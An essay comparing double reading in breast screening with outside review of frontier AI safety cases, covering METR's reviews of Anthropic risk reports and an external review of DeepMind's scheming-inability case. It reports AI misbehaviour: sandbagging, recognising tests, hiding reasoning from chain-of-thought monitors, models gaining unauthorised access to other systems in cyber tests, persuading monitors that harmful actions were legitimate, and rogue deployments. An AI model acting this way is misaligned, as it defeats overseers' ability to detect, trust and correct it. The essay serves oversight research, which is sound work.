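# Lessons from medical double reading for independent review of AI safety cases

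## Double reading, second opinions and AI safety cases

Double reading means that two readers each judge the same medical image or specimen. Its best-known use is in breast screening, where healthy women have a mammogram (X-rays of both breasts) every two or three years. In European programmes, two specialists normally read each mammogram. A second opinion is a related but less formal practice, in which a patient with a serious diagnosis, or the patient's doctor, asks another specialist to look again. Both practices exist because skilled people miss things, and the hope is that a second skilled person will miss different things.

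Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An outside reviewer, a person or body the developer does not employ, may then assess the safety case. This is also a second reading, but hardly anyone has measured how well it works. Screening programmes, by contrast, have long recorded what each reader decided and what happened to the women afterwards. How much of that evidence applies to AI depends on how similar the two jobs are.

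### Two readers, one mammogram

Women of screening age in England have a mammogram every three years, and *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that the United Kingdom as a whole carries out more than 2 million a year. The readers are radiologists, breast clinicians or specially trained radiographers (the staff who take X-rays), and each must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. The first reader examines the images, compares them with any earlier ones, and records a decision either to return the woman to routine screening or to recall her for further tests because the reader suspects cancer. The second reader then examines the same images and also records a decision.

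A woman who is recalled goes to a clinic for further tests, which may include more X-ray views, an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. In the English data analysed in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), nearly four in five recalled women turned out not to have cancer.

Programmes differ on whether the second reader knows the first reader's decision. In blinded reading, the second reader cannot see it before recording their own. English screening software hides the first opinion by showing the word "Entered" in its place. The first reader turns blinding on or off, and the second reader can reverse that choice. In Cooper and colleagues' study of 1.1 million women who attended screening between 2012 and 2014, only 34% had a blinded second reader. Second readers who could see a recall decision agreed with it more often than blinded readers did. Psychologists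 call this anchoring, where an opinion seen beforehand pulls a person's own judgement towards it.

In double reading, "independent" may mean only that a second person looked, whatever that person had already seen. Cooper and colleagues describe all of these readings as independent, including the two-thirds without blinding, and *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) even gives "independent" as another name for non-blinded reading. A contract for an "independent" review of an AI system could easily be ambiguous in the same way.

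### When the readers differ

The English readers disagreed about roughly 3.5% of women. A programme needs a rule for those cases, and three are common.

The simplest rule is to recall a patient if either reader says so. The southern Dutch screening region that Coolen and colleagues studied between 2013 and 2015 used this rule, with no arbitration. Such a programme acts on every cancer that either reader spots, but also on both readers' false alarms. The evidence review for the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) treats those extra false alarms as an unavoidable drawback of the rule.

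Under a consensus rule, the two readers discuss the case and decide together. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) describes Norway's version in detail. Each radiologist rates each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both give a 1, the woman goes back to routine screening. If either gives a 2 or higher, the two discuss the case and bring in a third radiologist if they cannot agree. The discussions matter because nearly a quarter of the cancers the programme found came from cases in which one of the two had given a 1. Sweden does much the same with a yes or no instead of a score, according to *VAI-B*, a paper on a Swedish platform for testing AI on mammograms.

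In arbitration, a third reader or a group makes the decision. Cooper and colleagues drew their data from a trial in which all 46 English centres used arbitration, 13 with a single third reader and 33 with a group of two or more. Germany combines the last two rules. Both readers work without seeing each other's opinion, then discuss anything suspicious with a third physician, as *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* describes. In Germany and Norway, and at some English centres, a case can go to the meeting even when both readers want a recall, so the meeting can overturn an agreement as well as settle a dispute.

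Single reading is the norm in the United States. As of July 2026, the European Commission's guidelines still suggest double reading with consensus or arbitration over single reading. They also suggest not replacing the second reader with AI software that supports a single reader, though the Commission rates the evidence on this point as very low certainty.

### How a second opinion differs

Screening programmes have two readers examine every woman's images, whereas second opinions go to patients who already have a diagnosis, usually a serious or doubtful one. The second specialist also usually knows the first diagnosis before seeing the slides or scans, because it is in the referral letter. So the rate at which second opinions change diagnoses describes the patients who sought one, and it may be far from the error rate among everyone else. Second opinions also miss most cases in which a doctor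 wrongly told people they were well, because those people seldom ask for another look.

Some screening schemes give a second reading only to cases under consideration for recall. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* (an ACR, or abnormal call rate, is the share of screens that a reader calls abnormal) treats this as the most realistic option for Canada, given its resources. The second reader can cancel false alarms but cannot find a cancer that the first reader missed, because the second reader never sees those images.

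Doctors use "concurrence" to mean a second reviewer's agreement with the first reviewer's conclusion. The value of concurrence depends on how the case reached the second reviewer and what that reviewer already knew.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women and follows them all for two years. These counts are invented:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
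| Recalled | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Not recalled | 20 | 9,580 | 9,600 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reading finds (60 of 80, or 75%). Specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reading passes (9,580 of 9,920, or about 97%). Positive predictive value is the share of recalls that turn out to be cancer (60 of 400, or 15%). The 20 women in the lower left cell have interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due.

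The proportions are close to those in Norway, where Martiniussen and colleagues reported a recall rate of 4.1% and, per 1,000 women, 6.2 cancers found at screening and 1.9 interval cancers.

A specificity of 97% is compatible with a positive predictive value of 15% because cancer is rare. Recalling 3% of the many healthy women produces far more recalls than recalling three-quarters of the few women with cancer. For the same reason, a reader who recalled no one would be right 99.2% of the time but would find no cancer.

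Interval cancers also need careful interpretation, because they include tumours that were too small to see at the screen or not there yet, as well as those the readers missed. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms, knowing that a cancer had later appeared, and could see it in only 20–25% of cases. By that measure, four or five of the 20 invented cancers could have been found at the screen. The count also grows with the length of follow-up, which is two years in Norway and three in England, so a shorter follow-up makes a programme seem more sensitive than it is. The European Commission lowered its confidence in the pooled accuracy figures for double reading partly because one study had followed women for one year, another for two and another for three.

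### What a safety case contains

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Accidents prompted the change in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had traditionally shown that something was safe by following specific design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s threw doubt on this approach, because a company could follow every rule without ever assessing whether its system as a whole was safe. A safety case requires everyone to assume that the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe enough.

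Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts and illustrate each with an imaginary AI model. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. In their example, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and the developer must write a new case once the model has improved beyond a set margin. The objective is the standard to meet. In the example, the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below one in 10 million per year. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply that the system meets the objective. The evidence supports those claims, and can include test results or a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave.

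A real example is the safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) later reviewed it from outside. The safety case's main claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument is, first, that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (roughly, a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running) to do such harm, and second, that this model lacks at least one of the two. The evidence for the second step is a set of tests on stand-in tasks, in which the model did not reliably show either ability.

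Each step is a load-bearing claim, meaning that the conclusion would change if it were false. For example, if a model could do severe harm without much stealth, a poor score on the stealth tests would not show that it was safe, even if the testers had done their work well.

Developers write their own safety cases partly because they know the system best and have the staff and computing power to test it. Buhl and colleagues add that the format lets each developer choose the methods that suit its system, and that writing an explicit argument helps expose gaps in it. Barrett and colleagues found plenty to criticise in the DeepMind case but still recommend that organisations write their own cases and take responsibility for them.

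An AI system's developer knows it best but also has a motive to conclude that it is safe. Barrett and colleagues give confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as the reasons for outside review, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe companies "checking their own homework". Engineers in older industries call the result "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues explain as a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe they do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and grants that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

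### Matching the parts

| Breast screening | Review of a safety case |
|---|---|
| Mammogram | Evidence, such as test results and records of safeguards |
| First reader | The developer's internal assessor |
| Second reader | The outside reviewer |
| Recall | A concern that delays or restricts the model |
| Interval cancer | A harm that comes to light after approval |
| Sensitivity | Share of real faults that the review finds |
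| Specificity | Share of sound claims that the review passes |
| Positive predictive value | Share of raised concerns that turn out to be real |

Recall is probably the most useful of these parallels. A reader can recall a woman for more tests without proving that she has cancer, and screening programmes accept four false alarms for every cancer found this way. By that standard, an outside reviewer whose concerns all proved correct would be raising too few. The right ratio for AI may be different. A needless recall means a clinic visit and some frightening days, while a needless delay to a model costs its developer a great deal of money, and a missed fault could harm far more people than a missed tumour.

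The internal assessor is often several people. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines. Under these, a staff member from outside the training team writes a dissenting report on each safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run, just as one vote is enough under the Dutch rule. But the dissenter and the leaders all work for the company, so they belong with the first reader in the table. The second reader would be a body like Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR or Transluce, the four organisations that OpenAI named as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026.

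AI review also has a separate decision-maker, a role that hardly exists in screening. A mammogram reader's decision takes effect either at once or after the meeting. Buhl and colleagues describe three stages for a safety case: the developer writes it, somebody reviews it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator acts on it. Unless the reviewer is also the regulator, the reviewer can only advise, and a model is held back only if somebody with the power to do so acts on the reviewer's concern.

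### Where the match fails

Safety cases are few, and no two are much alike. The Dutch radiologists in Coolen and colleagues' study each read at least 10,000 mammograms a year, all from the same model of machine. Barrett and colleagues' team of six spent about four person-months on a single safety case. At that pace, one full-time reviewer would finish three a year, too few to build up a track record. If a reviewer had seen ten safety cases with a serious fault and caught the fault in eight, the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity would run from about 44% to 97%, so they might miss more than half of serious faults or almost none. Counting claims instead of whole cases gives a larger sample, but many claims in one case rely on the same few tests and so tend to fail together. Practice on one case may also not prepare a reviewer for the next, because the claims to check may be different.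 Buhl and colleagues expect current cases to be based on the claim that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and later ones on the claim that safeguards will hold or that a dangerous model will not use its abilities.

Mammogram readers' decisions can usually be checked against what happens to the patient. A biopsy settles most doubtful recalls, and interval cancers appear in the records within two or three years. A safety case can be badly wrong without anything happening. Buhl and colleagues sketch a standard in which the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in 10 million. If a developer claimed to meet that standard but had underestimated the risk a thousandfold, the true chance could be close to one in 10,000 a year, and the first year would still almost certainly pass without such an event. By then the developer might have replaced the model anyway.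 Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so there is no fixed interval over which to count the misses. Smaller faults do come to light after release and are worth recording, but they are a poor guide to whether reviewers would have caught a rare, catastrophic one. Seeded faults, which are known defects planted in a case to measure whether reviewers find them, can partly substitute for the missing outcome data.

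A third difference is who chooses the evidence. In screening, a radiographer takes standard views of every woman, and the reader has no say in which parts of the breast appear. An AI developer decides which tests to run and on which version of the model, picks the results that go into the safety case, and then argues from them. The closest medical equivalent is a second opinion based on slides chosen by the first doctor. A reviewer who works only from the developer's selection will share many of the developer's blind spots. Their errors will then be correlated, meaning that they miss the same things more often than chance would produce. If each of two reviewers misses a quarter of all faults and their misses are unrelated, about 6% of faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, the full 25% get past and the second review adds nothing. Barrett and colleagues met this problem early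 in the published DeepMind case, which did not set out how the model would be used inside the company or fully analyse the ways it could do harm, so they had to work these out themselves. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

Feakins and colleagues would object to the comparison with a mammogram, which is a snapshot on a given day. In older industries, a safety case grows with the system from its first design until its retirement. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing the finished engine is one step among many. They criticize existing work on AI safety cases for relying on tests of the finished model, a habit the mammogram comparison could encourage. The comparison fits a review of test results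 much better than a review of how a company designed and trained its model.

Finally, an AI model, unlike a tumour, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Barrett and colleagues object, among other things, that the DeepMind case offers no proof that the model did not sandbag. According to 卜, OpenAI asks staff in its guidelines to track whether models notice tests and adjust to them. Screening has a faint parallel in dense breast tissue, which can hide a cancer from both readers, but density shows on the picture, so the readers know the case is hard. A sandbagged test result looks just like a genuine one, so a second reviewer who reads it as carefully as the first will come to the same wrong conclusion, even if blinded to the developer's opinion. Evidence of another kind might help, such as measurements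 of the model's internal workings or records of what it does when it has no reason to suspect a test.

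## How outsiders review frontier AI safety cases now

Few outside reviews of frontier safety cases are public, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, wrote most of them. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of documents in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argued that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe was low. Anthropic calls them risk reports, but they work like safety cases, with claims, evidence and a conclusion. METR agreed with the main conclusion in all five reviews.

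That record might mean that Anthropic was right each time, or that METR is easy to persuade. We can't tell which from the verdicts alone. It helps more to know what METR saw, what it objected to and what Anthropic changed as a result.

### The 2025 pilot

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first of these documents, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties that Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy. They concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Their general claims about Opus 4 were that it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. They also examined nine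 ways sabotage might happen, such as poisoning a later model's training data.

An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process. A few METR staff had commented informally on earlier drafts of the report before the review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft with its planned redactions. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic also shared a draft of its Alignment Stress-Testing team's internal review. METR therefore had both the developer's conclusion and an internal reviewer's opinion of it early on, much as most second readers in the English screening data could see the first reader's decision.

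METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability. Another was that, during training, the model had never tried to make test results misleading, and that Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught any attempt. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which the public has not seen.

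One of Anthropic's answers to METR turned out to be wrong. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out of the text without behaving any better. Anthropic first told METR that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This mattered because the report's argument depended on the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. METR did not find the error itself, and probably could not have done so from the documents, but its question was specific enough that Anthropic checked.

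METR also wanted to compare the checklist with accounts from employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The comparison was a good idea and the closest the process came to a blinded reading, but one interview is very little evidence.

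METR graded its objections to Anthropic's report as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue made a claim meaningfully less certain but did not change the main conclusion, and a critical issue was likely to affect that conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical issues. Since some of the final 12 were new, more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared, many of them because Anthropic had changed its report. Someone who read only the published review would see about half of what METR had raised. A commissioner therefore needs both the first and final lists of objections to measure what outside review achieves.

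The three remaining significant issues concerned what Anthropic's tests could have missed:

- Opus 4 might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without ever putting them into words, especially if training had discouraged it from doing so.
- It might recognise tests without reasoning about them, which would make good behaviour in those tests less reassuring.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data.

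METR still agreed that the risk was low, because the model's abilities were limited and earlier models had given no cause for alarm. The review took about ten weeks.

Nearly all the evidence came from Anthropic. METR had its own earlier measurements of how long a task the models could complete, but it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how far the company had scaled up training. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitoring with its own data but decided, after consulting Anthropic's researchers, that the data didn't match the behaviour the company was monitoring for. The decision may well have been right, but it left METR without its own test of something it had doubts about.

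### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

In March 2026 METR reviewed a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied an unredacted version dated 11 February and a revised one dated 3 March, and METR published a separate review of each. METR recommends reading the review of the February version because it describes the report as METR first received it. Publishing both reviews is an improvement on the pilot because readers can compare them and see what changed.

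METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was to Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests for whether a model behaves as its developer intends. METR said the model might have noticed it was being tested, and pointed to some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so there could be more. It thought several supporting claims were weak without further work. It also admitted it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

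Nobody has that last piece of evidence when deciding whether to release a model. METR was like a second reader who looks at a mammogram some weeks late and already knows that the woman feels well. A review that a board commissions before release would have to reach its verdict without this evidence, and METR says it would have been less confident in its own verdict without it.

The evidence was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic's search for incidents had missed a set of transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. Anthropic disclosed three of them in July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR,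 staff came across the missed transcripts and found the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

When METR took some comfort in March from the lack of major incidents, Anthropic already had a record of one in its files but didn't know it. METR's statement was not false, because it was about public use and this incident happened in a test without the usual safeguards. But how reassuring a lack of known incidents is depends on how thoroughly people have searched for them. Similarly, a screening programme that never checked the cancer registry would report very few interval cancers.

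Anthropic's own staff found both the missed transcripts and the wrong answer about training pressure because they were preparing something for an outsider. A count of the faults that a reviewer finds would leave out these problems.

In May 2026 METR reviewed a different argument, from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, about whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development (R&D). Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low, based partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also had a gap, because AI might greatly speed up research,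 and so add to the danger, long before it could fully automate research.

METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

This is the most instructive of the five reviews because METR separated two judgments that are easy to confuse. It found that the model was safe enough, but that the safety case did not show this. A company could truthfully announce that an outside reviewer had agreed with its conclusion, and a board that heard only this would not know that the company's method had failed. The next model might be more capable, and the claim that it was safe would then rest only on the same method. Anyone who commissions a review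 should ask for both judgments separately.

As in March, METR wrote two versions of its review. In the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to publish an amended report, and recommends the original version of the review to readers.

### Low risk, for a different reason

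Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains a far longer argument about misalignment, divided into eight main claims. Two of these are that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm is low from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. In one section, Claude reviews the assessment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), describes their findings in detail.

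The reviewers agreed that as of 15 July 2026 the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They also did not believe that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Their conclusion is about as reassuring as a radiologist telling a woman that she probably has no cancer, but that her images might not show it if she did.

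Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert abilities to estimate whether a model could get past its internal monitoring. The reviewers objected that the benchmark left out some methods, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which models had since done in real incidents. They also pointed out that at least one incident fitted the category of unknown, context-dependent misalignment that the report had called unlikely, which cast doubt on the reasoning behind that claim.

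The internal version also included examples of past worrying behaviour and how the monitoring had responded. After reading these, the METR reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker, and two forms of sabotage of safety research more likely, than the public version suggested. 春夏冬 reports that they recommended publishing four of the redacted items. In the pilot, METR had approved of Anthropic's redactions. Only someone who has read both versions can tell the public whether the missing parts matter, so an outside reviewer can usefully do this even when it has no other objections.

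Reasons matter more in reviewing safety cases than in screening, where two radiologists who clear the same woman for different reasons have still made the same decision. If a model is safe because of its safeguards, a somewhat more capable successor may be safe too, but if it is safe only because it is weak, the next model needs a new argument. METR and Anthropic agreed about July, but METR's reasons are much less reassuring about later models.

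### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published two more documents on 5 November 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's own estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses what the company wrote on the subject in August.

METR had much better access than in October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly six person-months. METR interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.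 METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Anthropic could still refuse individual requests, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), although METR got more than it had expected. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had reached no conclusion on this by then. A commissioner who wants a question answered should write it into the contract at the start, because a developer may be less keen on it halfway through.

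Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but reasonable changes to the method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The wider range better reflects METR's uncertainty, because the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the speed-up.

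The review of the August report centered on a small difference in wording. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. People who read only the public report can't see any of this, but a second reader with access to the original evidence can catch a summary that is technically correct but misleading.

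METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Both statements concern the same part of Anthropic's policy, but they do not confirm each other, because METR was judging the July models.

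### Four companies at once

In May 2026 METR also published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents inside four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR chose this question itself rather than starting from a safety case. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally.

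METR examined whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a small one, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. All the companies saw a draft a week before publication, but none had the right to approve the final text. METR called this a meaningful improvement on its earlier arrangements, some of which had required companies' approval.

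METR also acknowledged weaknesses. Any company could withdraw without the public learning of it until it approved the use of its information. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It said it made these choices partly to maintain good working relationships.

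The right to leave silently is probably the most damaging of these terms. If hospitals could withdraw from a screening audit after seeing their own results, the published average would come from the hospitals that were happy with theirs. Nobody has shown that a company left METR's pilot this way, but readers cannot rule it out. Publishing the list of participants at the start would be a simple fix.

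METR has also tested developers' monitoring directly, whereas a review of a safety case might accept the developer's written claim that it works. METR lists exercises in which it attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that a three-week exercise of this kind at OpenAI, conducted with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found weaknesses in the monitoring as it stood in July 2026. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its live systems, but METR had not verified the fixes.

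### A review with almost no contact

An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was published in April 2026. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes six people working on the review about one day a week for three months, using published material. Google DeepMind clarified what it had meant by the main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but it had no say over what the reviewers published.

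Each of the six reviewers first read the safety case alone and noted concerns. They then worked on it together, checking the logic, listing ways the model could cause harm, and building arguments for the opposite conclusion. Two of them each took one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work. The reviewers were initially blinded to one another's views but knew the developer's conclusion, which was in the paper.

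The reviewers' strongest objection was to Google DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires the stealth of the most skilled humans. Google DeepMind had based this claim on the idea that ordinary oversight stops everyone else. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found two. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of the normal checks.

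The reviewers also checked the sources cited for the claim that a model would need situational awareness. The sources supported only the weaker claim that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model or had written it purely as research.

Because Barrett and colleagues worked at a distance from the developer, they could not resolve some ambiguities in the safety case. It applied to "internal deployment", but they could not establish whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not define severe harm, so they used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. METR could have settled such points with a message to the developer. Contact with the developer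 might also have removed some of the objections, as it did for about half of those in METR's pilot.

Working from a published document, the team found a serious weakness in a central premise in four person-months. That is encouraging for a commissioner who cannot get access to a company. The team could not check whether the test results were correct or whether the developer had left out unfavourable ones, and those checks require access. One review of one safety case also can't establish that reviewers without access find more, particularly as the developer, argument and method all differed from those in METR's work. METR's May review was at least as hard on Anthropic's reasoning.

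### Who controls the published text

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has also reviewed Anthropic's work. According to 春夏冬, its pilot review, published in July 2026, covered chemical and biological risks in the February risk report. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible for known weapons, and low but quite uncertain for new ones. Its terms differed again from METR's:

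| Review | What the reviewer had | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Draft report, internal review, written answers, one interview to check them | Review it before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| METR, four companies, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | Redact its own non-public information, or leave silently |
| SecureBio, July 2026 | Unredacted report, 110 extra pages, answers to over 70 questions in two months | Veto or redact |
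| METR, 20 October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Veto or redact |
| METR, 5 November 2026 | Private risk report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Redact any non-public information |
| Barrett and colleagues, April 2026 | Published material | Comment on a draft |

A developer with the right to redact may not use it. Anthropic made no changes to METR's text in the pilot, and Jurkovic and colleagues report only minor edits and an improvement to their methods, with no redactions or altered conclusions. But in November, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the subjects it could not discuss.

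It makes sense that the review with the deepest access lost the most to redactions. Reviewers who have studied a company's training data for weeks may be unable to explain their conclusions without revealing secrets, while those who have seen only a written report have few to reveal. METR's deeper access made its opinion better informed, but the public had to take that opinion largely on trust. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

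Ajeya Cotra had argued against this kind of trust six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI company Hugging Face, thinks developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather outsiders produced new evidence, and published as much of it as they could, than checked a safety case. One of her reasons is that other scientists can judge the evaluators from published evidence, but can't tell from a verdict alone whether a reviewer was careful or just friendly to the developer. This is a good argument, and it is especially strong while one organisation does most of the reviewing and critics dispute its independence.

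She may be too pessimistic about checking safety cases. Anthropic's claim about training pressure and Google DeepMind's claim about stealth were both precise enough to be proved wrong. But outsiders found the weaknesses in them by asking for new evidence or bringing their own, which is close to what she recommends.

### Employee-like access since October 2026

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it will show the material to outsiders and let them publish reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes owning no shares in the company they review.

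春夏冬 reports that six METR staff have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them about alignment risks as they would to a colleague. The METR staff may not see customer data, legally privileged material or, without special approval, the design of the models. They must also keep their work separate from the rest of METR, because METR also works with Anthropic's competitors.

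Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what information evaluators need for a narrow investigation, and they need its approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic may demand redactions only in categories agreed beforehand, and the evaluators may state publicly whether they thought those redactions were justified. The top tier, which so far contains only METR, has the same publication rights and employee-like access. Even in this tier, Anthropic makes the final decision on whether information falls into a protected category.

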